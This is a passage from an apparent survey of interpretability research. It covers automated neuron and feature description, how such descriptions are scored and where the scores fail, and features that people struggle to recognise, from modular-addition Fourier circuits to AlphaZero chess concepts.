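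Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known cases. In 2019, he and Chris Olah identified one of them, a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seems to spread out over a number of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

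His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with architectural improvements that have since become common, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the network had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, the mixing should have remained. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts rather than combinations of unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

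For language models, Cammarata blames the tools as well. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", but the tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. He also describes how what a neuron detects can change during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

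These numbers are less solid than the result for InceptionV1. Cammarata himself says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. They also come from a much larger model than the one-layer transformer whose median neuron scored 0, so better tools may account for only part of the improvement.

The two sides could agree about which inputs activate a neuron and still disagree about whether it is polysemantic. Someone who saw only the top examples for the "iy" neuron might call them unrelated, while someone who had watched the neuron develop would not. Tigges and colleagues try to make this judgment less subjective by grouping a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others, although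 they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Their descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

Even if each neuron had a clear function, a model could still use superposition to represent further features as combinations of neurons. Understanding each neuron separately may therefore not be enough to understand what they do together. Many neurons work together, and their number grows with model size. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

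A description that predicts activations well on ordinary text may also fail on other inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone has seen it. The inputs that would cause such behaviour may be unlike anything in the corpus. Even switching from Quora to Wikipedia was enough to make Bolukbasi and colleagues' first description of neuron 221 fail.

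## Can language models do the comparing, and how are their answers checked?

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in its MLPs. Spending five minutes reading examples for each one would take a person about 13 years of full-time work, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of directions. Researchers therefore show the examples to a language model and ask it what they have in common, which they call automated interpretability. A language model will usually name a pattern when asked for one, as the annotators in the BERT study did, so most of the difficulty is in checking whether the pattern is right.

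### The pipeline

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record how active the neuron or direction is at each token.
2. Pick some excerpts in which it is active, either the strongest ones or a sample from across the range, and set others aside for testing.
3. Show the picked excerpts to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description.
4. Give a language model, the scorer, only the description, and ask it to predict the activity in the excerpts set aside.
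5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a widely used version, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They give their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. The prompt also includes solved examples. In one, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

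### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is one of three common ways to score a description. The scorer predicts how active the neuron is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "The old bridge was closed" are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. A scorer given only the description "responds to bridges" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.97.

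Detection is the easier task of judging whether the neuron is active anywhere in the excerpt. The table shows an invented test for a neuron that an explainer has described as responding to "the word 'bridge' and names for kinds of bridge". Ten of the excerpts activate the neuron and ten don't.

| Active excerpts, strongest first | Prediction | Silent excerpts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | active | The soup needs more salt. | silent |
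| We crossed the suspension bridge on foot. | active | She plays bridge on Tuesdays. | active |
| The old bridge was closed. | active | Parliament meets in October. | silent |
| Repairs to the bridge took a year. | active | His cousin sells carpets. | silent |
| A drawbridge guards the castle. | active | The file would not open. | silent |
| A footbridge joins the two parks. | active | Snow fell all night. | silent |
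| Traffic stopped on the viaduct. | active | Add the two fractions. | silent |
| The ferry leaves at noon. | silent | The band played two encores. | silent |
| The tunnel runs under the bay. | silent | Owls hunt at night. | silent |
| They waded across at the ford. | silent | He forgot his umbrella. | silent |

The scorer is right about seven of the active excerpts and nine of the silent ones, so the detection score is 16/20, or 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. The mistakes on the ferry, the tunnel and the ford suggest that the neuron responds to ways of crossing something, and that the description covers only the strongest cases.

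The score depends heavily on which excerpts we choose, even when the description and the neuron stay the same. If all ten active excerpts had come from the top of the range, the scorer would probably have recognised every one, for a score of 0.95. If the ten silent excerpts had been about card games, dental bridges and the bridge of a violin, the scorer might have been wrong about all of them, for a score of 0.35.

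*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the same format of ten active and ten silent excerpts, and draws the active ones in proportion to their strength. The study tests a network designed to keep only its most active neurons. The average score across 100 randomly chosen neurons was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

Fuzzing is like detection, but the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the right ones. If the description is "references to bridges", the mark in "The old bridge was closed" should be on "bridge" and not on "old". This tests whether the description identifies the right tokens, whereas detection tests whether it identifies the right kind of text.

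Scoring methods can disagree sharply about the same description. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". The explainer described it as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scorer can easily recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any text contains such verbs. Another feature responds to parts of web links. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of each link were active.

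Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the excerpts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The researchers recommend using more than one score.

### The first large study

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) were the first to use a language model on this scale, in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They collected activations for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 describe each neuron from the excerpts that activated it most strongly. They then used GPT-4 again to score the descriptions by simulation.

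More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The researchers considered most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, and they found some interesting ones that GPT-4 had failed to understand. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when the researchers asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

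OpenAI also pointed out that these descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. A neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The description "full stops" would score well in both cases.

### An audit of the best-rated neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), a separate group from the one behind *InversionView*, examined how far the highest scores could be trusted. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and tested those descriptions in two ways.

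For the observational test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They then searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those fitted the description. On average, neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and only 50% of the words that activated them fitted the descriptions (the recall). For example, the neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

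The usual way to combine the two numbers is their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, it was zero. So the descriptions contained real information, but they were wrong far more often than a score of 0.8 suggests. Among the 300 neurons, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though all the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to reveal much of a relationship.

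Huang, Geiger and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. GPT-4's score came from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not "2001", and the description says "2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the error only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If 1% of all excerpts do, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the description could get a perfect score the other 95% of the time.

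The intervention test used activation patching to check whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. If a neuron described as responding to years carries the year, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers set up similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places. They also intervened on groups of neurons, since the model might spread a concept over many of them.

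They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They then ranked the neurons in each layer by how well the concept explained them according to GPT-4, and replaced the activations of the top-ranked ones. For most tasks this worked about as well as replacing the same number of random neurons. The exception was numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons directly by how closely their activity followed the concept worked much better than either method, so more influential neurons did exist.

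Some of the trouble comes from vague descriptions, which are hard to prove wrong and which a scorer has to guess how broadly to read. For example, the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to".

### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

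Paulo and colleagues designed their pipeline for sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and used it to describe millions of these features. They replaced simulation with tests that need less computation, mainly fuzzing and detection, and tested each description more thoroughly than Bills and colleagues had. When comparing methods, they used 100 excerpts that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, with ten of the latter from each tenth of the activation range.

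The median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned to features at random and 0.54 for descriptions of features from an autoencoder with random weights. Neurons scored much lower than trained features, even when the researchers counted a neuron as active only if it was among the most active at that token.

Other researchers have since reported better results for neurons, partly because these researchers focus on strong activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. Individual neurons had several meanings over a broad range of activations, but their top activations could be as consistent as those of transcoder features.

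The choice of excerpts also affects the description. An explainer given only the strongest excerpts tends to write a specific description that doesn't fit weaker activations, while one given excerpts from the whole range may write something too broad. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.74 on detection. Excerpts from the whole range led to a description that also mentioned "buff" and Buffy, the television character, and it scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest excerpts worked better. They were clearly about food and leftovers, and their description scored 0.89. With excerpts from the whole range, the explainer missed this and wrote about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.54.

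A low score doesn't always mean that a feature has no clear meaning, because some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, although its inputs have no simple description. In general, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain by what they did to the output.

### Labels from the top five examples

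Labels can do badly on examples whose activations rank just below those used to write them. A small experiment in May 2026 tested this on 40 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a label from the five excerpts with the highest activations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the label to try to recognise the next ten among excerpts from other features. The average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance.

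One feature's label was about Redbubble, a website that prints designs on products. The three excerpts that activated the feature most strongly mentioned Redbubble, but the fourth looked like the FAQ page of a honey shop, the seventh was a note about a software fix, and the eighth was an article about Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit.

The experimenter later judged the split between the top five and the next ten inadequate, because labels written from the strongest excerpts often miss the weaker ones. This probably explains some of the result, and Redbubble is an example that fits the explanation well. It may not explain all of it, since two other ways of writing the labels also scored close to chance, and the experimenter suspected that the tests might be at fault too. The experiment covered only 40 features and used an unusual split, so it is better evidence about this way of writing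 labels than about automated interpretability in general.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

In all these pipelines, the explainer sees the excerpts once and writes its answer. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises this approach because the explainer gets no feedback about how well its description matches the neuron's activations, and because a single description of a neuron with several meanings tends to be vague. NeuronScope instead uses several language models to propose descriptions, separate the different meanings and revise the results.

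An agent can also run its own experiments. It might look at excerpts from different parts of a neuron's activation range, form a hypothesis, write new sentences that should or shouldn't activate the neuron, and run them through the network. If a sentence about a ferry activated a neuron that the agent had described as responding to bridges, the agent would revise the description and test it again. This is close to how a person would study a neuron, and it produces inputs that a corpus search might never find.

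Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire used agents to write the neuron descriptions that reached 95% accuracy in telling a neuron's passages from random text. Telling them from closely related passages would have been harder.

In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off, which worsened the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a language model had simulated from the description. In the high-activation range, this recovered 73% of the recoverable loss. A simulation score counts all deviations from the real activations equally, but this test penalises only those that affect the model's predictions. The result is therefore evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons contribute, at least when they are strongly active.

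The agents' descriptions could also be used to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be difficult if the descriptions only fitted coincidences in the corpus. This result doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, because a description could be right about what activates a neuron most strongly and still miss other kinds of input that activate it.

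A neuron with a high score can still have more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which divides neurons into more specific parts, describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M that has an automated interpretability score of 0.93 but responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divided this neuron into 24 parts.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A description can be correct even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia language models and on copies with randomized weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions.

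The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest, with 70 million. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. So the scores sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones, but not reliably.

Even an untrained network starts with the same embedding every time it processes "bridge", and its random layers probably preserve enough of that embedding for an autoencoder to find a direction that responds to "bridge". The description "the word 'bridge'" would then be accurate and score well. To check that the scores could fall, Heap and colleagues also tested a trained network in which every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared. This left nothing consistent to describe, and the scores were close to chance.

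The features of the trained and random networks did differ in how many words they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens, which is 0 bits if all of the activation is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later features were less tied to particular words. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

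Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything of interest in a trained network, so researchers should run the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the network for comparison. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest. Paulo and colleagues used a different control, in which they randomised the autoencoder and left the language model trained. This tests whether training the autoencoder makes a difference, not whether the language model has learned anything.

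### One description for many features

A description can also fit its feature well but fit many others equally well, which McCann (2026) calls descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. McCann looked at 722 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that other researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

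To measure how much a label tells us about which feature it belongs to, McCann calculated the uncertainty that remains after we read it:

H = Σ (n / N) log₂ n

Here N is the number of features, n is the number that share a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels. For four features, H is 0 if their labels all differ and 2 bits if they all have the same label, because we then still have to choose between four. For the 722 features, H was 2.85 bits, so knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty as choosing between seven features.

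Detection can't reveal this problem because it tests each feature against text that doesn't activate that feature, not against other features. Suppose one feature responds to road bridges, another responds to railway bridges, and both are labeled "bridges". If the non-activating excerpts are random text, both could score close to 1.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature with the ones most similar to it. Suppose one feature activates on a text about a road bridge but not on one about a railway bridge, and a similar feature does the reverse. The scorer would be given both texts and a label for the first feature, and would have to pick the text more likely to activate it. The label "bridges" fits both texts, so the score would be around chance, about 0.5. With the label "road bridges", it could be close to 1.

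It is less clear how common the problem is in automated pipelines. McCann expects it to be worse there but studied only labels written by people. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels in the collection contain the word "singular" or "plural", so the collection probably covers a narrow area of grammar, where repeated labels are likely. The 101 "plural nouns" features also come from two models and 18 layers, and some may do the same job at different stages. But the labellers' notes show that others differ in ways the short label leaves out, with one active in algebra and another in scientific text. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that a significant fraction of existing descriptions can't distinguish closely related features. McCann has not yet run the discrimination test, which would take roughly 32 times as many queries per feature as detection.

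## Why does the method miss features that people cannot easily recognise?

Every version of the method produces a set of inputs, and a person or a language model then has to find the property they share. We could have a complete and correct list of the inputs that activate a direction and still not recognise what distinguishes them from other inputs.

### A billion candidates and twenty examples

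Suppose that we can describe any text with 1,000 yes-or-no properties, such as "mentions an animal" or "is a question". Each is true of half of all texts, and knowing one tells us nothing about the others. A feature is present whenever three of these properties have particular values, for example when a text mentions an animal, is a question and is not in the past tense. The number of possible features of this form is

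(1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6) × 2³ = 1,329,336,000

We now receive twenty random texts that have the feature. The wrong candidates hardest to rule out have two of the three conditions right, and there are 3 × 997 × 2 = 5,982 of them. Each text has an even chance of meeting a candidate's wrong third condition, so the chance that all twenty meet it is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The expected number of these candidates that fit all twenty texts is therefore about 0.006, and candidates with fewer correct conditions add almost nothing. Twenty examples are nearly always enough to determine the answer.

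Twenty texts are not enough for a reader to find the feature by going through every candidate, which would take 42 years at one per second. It is faster to check the 1,000 properties one at a time and keep those that have the same value in all twenty texts, but this requires a list of the properties. If "is not in the past tense" isn't on the list, the reader will settle for "questions that mention an animal". That description fits all twenty texts and would fit twenty more that have the feature. The reader could discover that a property is missing only by seeing a text that matches the description but lacks the feature.

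The shortcut also fails for other rules, such as one where the feature is present when an odd number of the three properties are true. Each property is true of half the texts with the feature, just as it is of texts in general, so checking properties one at a time reveals nothing. Checking them in pairs doesn't help either. Forty examples are almost always enough to identify the right rule, but only if we consider the properties three at a time.

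A computer can do that quickly if someone gives it the list of properties and the form of the rule. In these examples, vocabulary and search limit us, rather than data. Faster search won't always help, because cryptographers can hide structure in data so well that, under standard assumptions, no efficient search recovers it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can even compute with data in this form.

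### How well people predict a unit's response

If people have found the property that a unit responds to, they should be able to predict its response to new inputs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine image networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

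For each unit, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new images and had to pick the one that activates the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. They didn't have to explain their choice, so someone who recognised a property without having a word for it could still do well.

When the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range, people were right about 80% of the time. Harder tests on two of the networks kept the same examples but used slightly less extreme new images. Accuracy fell sharply with images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and fell further with images from the 95th. The units people predicted best in the easy test were not necessarily the ones they predicted best in the harder tests. In another version, the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the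 unit as strongly as possible. People did worse with these even in the easy test, and at the 99th percentile their accuracy was close to chance.

A unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones, which would make the harder test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. That makes this possibility less likely, though a smooth curve can still come from a mixture of several kinds of image.

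We can't tell from the results why people failed. Some of these units may be polysemantic, so there was no single property to find, and others may respond to a property that the participants couldn't recognise. The task was no easier with newer or larger networks. People predicted the units of GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study, at least as well as those of the newer networks.

A real feature can be hard to recognise for at least four reasons. It may need an unfamiliar description, barely affect the distances between vectors, have no meaning in terms of the inputs, or go beyond what experts know.

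### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so we can run all of them through the network and can't be misled by missing examples. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

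One direction in the network's MLP activations closely follows the function

cos(2π × 42 × s / 113)

where s is the correct answer. The table shows the value of this function for a few answers.

| Answer | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 35 or 78 | 0.998 |
| 43 or 70 | 0.994 |
| 8 or 105 | 0.986 |
| 2 or 111 | −0.04 |
| 1 or 112 | −0.69 |

The direction doesn't follow the function exactly, so the inputs that activate it most strongly would be a mixture of pairs whose answers are 0, 35, 78, 43, 70, 8, 105 and a few others. Multiplying any of these answers by 42 gives a number within 3 of a multiple of 113, but a reader would struggle to find anything they have in common. They aren't all even or all prime, and they aren't close together. Adding 1 to an answer of 0 moves it almost as far from the function's peak as possible, whereas adding 35 hardly matters.

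Nanda and colleagues found this pattern with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. A wave's frequency is the number of complete cycles it makes between 0 and 113. The network's embeddings used only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later parts used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

The waves make sense if we think of the numbers as points on a circle. At frequency 42, each step of 1 is a turn through 42/113 of the circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network compares the resulting angle with the angle of every possible answer c, which gives c the score

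cos(2π × 42 × (a + b − c) / 113)

The right answer scores 1, but an answer that is wrong by 35 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell the two apart reliably. At frequency 14, the same wrong answer scores −0.52. The network adds up the scores at all five frequencies, which clearly separates the right answer from the rest.

The researchers checked that the network depends on these waves. Its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and its performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95%.

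We could have learned something about this network by comparing inputs. Near the output, the closest neighbours of a pair would probably be other pairs with the same answer, and "the answer is 37" would be a correct description of what the vector encodes. But we would not have discovered the circle from the list of inputs. We can easily test that idea on all 12,769 inputs, but only once someone has thought of it.

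Learning to recognise Fourier transforms doesn't mean we will recognise the next unfamiliar feature. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes them as elegant but specific to modular addition. Even networks trained on modular addition can differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that one-layer MLPs use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers, and that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism.

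### Features that barely move the vector

We can recognise a feature that neighbouring inputs share only if that feature helps determine which inputs are neighbours. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that a network may compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly.

Researchers trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the number of 1s among four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. In the activation vectors just before the output, however, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and the hard feature for only about 5%. A plot of these vectors along their two directions of greatest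 variance showed two clear clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and no visible effect of the hard question.

To see how this affects a neighbour search, suppose the easy feature has 50% of the variance, the hard one has 5%, and everything else varies independently of both. The average squared distance between two random vectors is again twice the total variance. If we set that variance to 1, the average squared distances are as follows.

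| The two inputs differ in | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| neither feature | 0.9 |
| the hard feature only | 1.1 |
| the easy feature only | 2.9 |
| both features | 3.1 |

Changing the easy feature more than triples the squared distance, while changing the hard one increases it by less than a quarter. Nearly all of an input's neighbours would therefore match it on the easy feature, but many would differ from it on the hard one. We would conclude that the vector encodes the easy feature and probably not notice that it also encodes the hard one.

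Yet the network uses the hard feature just as directly as the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between vectors with and without each feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This reversed the network's answer to one question and left the other answer alone, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller change than the easy one. It decides half of the network's output, even though it moves the vector only a little. As a rule of thumb, later layers may still read a property more easily if it moves the vector a long way, as Huang and colleagues argued in *InversionView*.

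Looking at single units doesn't avoid the problem. Units that carry information about the hard feature usually respond even more to the easy one, so the examples that activate them most strongly would tend to point to the easy feature too. Even if we collected lists that all have the hard feature, we would face the problem with odd numbers again, because each of the four entries would be 1 in half of the lists.

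One reason for the imbalance is that networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A second reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. To tell whether exactly one of X and Y is true, for example, a network can check for "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", or it can check that at least one is true but not both. The variance is then spread over several intermediate steps. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first and also counted every pattern of the four entries, the gap disappeared.

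Features that are rare in the training data, or that a transformer outputs later, also tend to have less variance. But the easier feature isn't always represented more strongly. In one experiment with pictures of objects, networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, as expected, but networks with them represented shape most strongly, although it was the hardest property to learn.

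Lampinen and colleagues argue that ignoring variance and treating every direction equally would introduce another large bias, because most directions are just noise. In their small network, all but two directions are irrelevant to the answers. They found similar biases with cosine similarity. In representational similarity analysis, networks trained only on hard questions could look less like each other than like networks trained on easy ones. Interventions help to confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that missed the hard feature.

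We could also remove the dominant feature and search again, as Balasubramanian and Feizi's system does. In this example, this would probably work, since the hard feature would then account for a tenth of the remaining variance instead of a twentieth of the total. But in a large model, we wouldn't know how many times to repeat the search before giving up.

### Tags that link one word to another

Some vectors may encode information that no description of the inputs could capture. Consider the text "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Lima." To say where Ann lives, a language model has to keep track of which person lives in which city. Representing only Ann, Bob, Rome and Lima isn't enough, because the same four features would be present if Ann lived in Lima and Bob in Rome.

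Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the ways in which a network could represent such links. One resembles the identifiers that databases use to connect records. The network adds the same tag to its vectors for "Ann" and "Rome", and a different tag to its vectors for "Bob" and "Lima". To find Ann's city, it looks for the city with the matching tag. They cite work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found evidence of this in language models. If t₁ and t₂ are the vectors of two tokens, a matrix A extracts their tags, and the tokens belong together when

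At₁ ≈ At₂

Suppose Ann and Rome have the tag (1, 0), and Bob and Lima have the tag (0, 1). To find out what (1, 0) means, we search a corpus for other tokens with this tag. We might find it on "key" and "drawer" in one text, "Tuesday" and "dentist" in another, and "France" and "goal" in a third. The pairs have nothing in common because the tag only marks which words in a text belong together, whatever those words mean.

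How serious this is depends on how a network assigns its tags. If the first pair in a text always received (1, 0), our search would reveal the pattern, and we could describe the tag as "belongs to the first pair mentioned". Wattenberg and Viégas say only that the tags could conceivably be random, as long as different tags in the same text are far apart. If they are random, neither more texts nor a better vocabulary would help. We would have to compare tokens within a single text and notice that their tags match in pairs. We could then swap the tags of Rome and Lima and check whether the model now outputs that Ann lives in Lima.

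### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

A feature can also have a meaning that no expert has learned to see. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in a chess program that is stronger than any person and learned without seeing human games.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, measured how well six human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be detected at different depths of another chess network, an 18-layer transformer. Accuracy was up to 85% in early layers and typically 50% to 65% by layer 15. The paper concludes that the later layers drift towards "alien representations".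 That is possible, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that other concepts have replaced the human ones. The later layers may also have dropped information that was no longer needed for choosing a move, or kept it in a form that the detectors missed.

Schut and colleagues therefore searched for new concepts directly. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. At each position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and one that it had considered but rated clearly lower. They then looked for a vector v that has a larger projection on the preferred continuation at every step:

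minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation vector after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding vector for the other continuation. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero. The researchers added more inequalities from continuations that branch off later, and reversed the inequalities to find concepts that AlphaZero avoided. In effect, the method used AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels.

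Most vectors found in this way aren't worth teaching to anyone, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if another AI system, after seeing examples of it, became better at playing positions that involve it. The second kept concepts that contain information present in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the filters removed 97.6% of the concepts and then 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2 in 100.

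For each remaining concept, the researchers found positions in which the best plan uses it. In one position, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece on that side and attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers say these concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and describe this one as roughly about manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

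Schut and colleagues then worked with four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved more puzzles. The researchers report that the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, and that their comments indicated they understood its plans. The teaching didn't always work, and the earlier version gives an example of a concept the grandmasters learned and one they didn't.

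Four people are too few to show how reliably this works, and they may have improved partly because they got used to the puzzles. The filter for novelty also compares AlphaZero's games with human games, which doesn't quite show that no player has ever had the idea. Still, the four were among the best players in the world, and they missed many of the moves until they had seen examples.

### Learning from examples without a description

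The chess study also suggests that we may not need to describe a feature, if examples can teach a concept that nobody can name. People learn to recognise faces and accents from examples, and a researcher who studied enough examples of a feature might learn to recognise it too.

This works best when the learner is already an expert and their answers can be checked. AlphaZero could supply the right move for every puzzle. For most features of a language model, we could check a learner's predictions against the activations, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did, though their participants had only 18 examples of each unit and usually no expertise.

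But someone who has learned from examples can't easily tell us what they have learned. A grandmaster may have picked up AlphaZero's concept or a simpler idea that leads to the same moves in these puzzles. The two might lead to different moves in an unusual position, but without a description of either we wouldn't know which positions to try. It would also be hard to pass the knowledge on, or to state a claim about the network that other researchers could test.

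### Changing one thing at a time

We can do much better by designing the inputs ourselves than by studying a list of them. In the network with 32 ones and zeros, we take one list and flip each entry in turn, leaving the others unchanged. Exactly four of these flips change the answer to the hard question, so we find the four entries that matter without searching through the 35,960 ways to choose them. We then try the 16 possible combinations of these four entries, and the rule that the number of ones among them must be odd is easy to see.

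Like minimal pairs of sentences, such contrasts cancel what the two inputs share, which also helps with features that barely affect distance.

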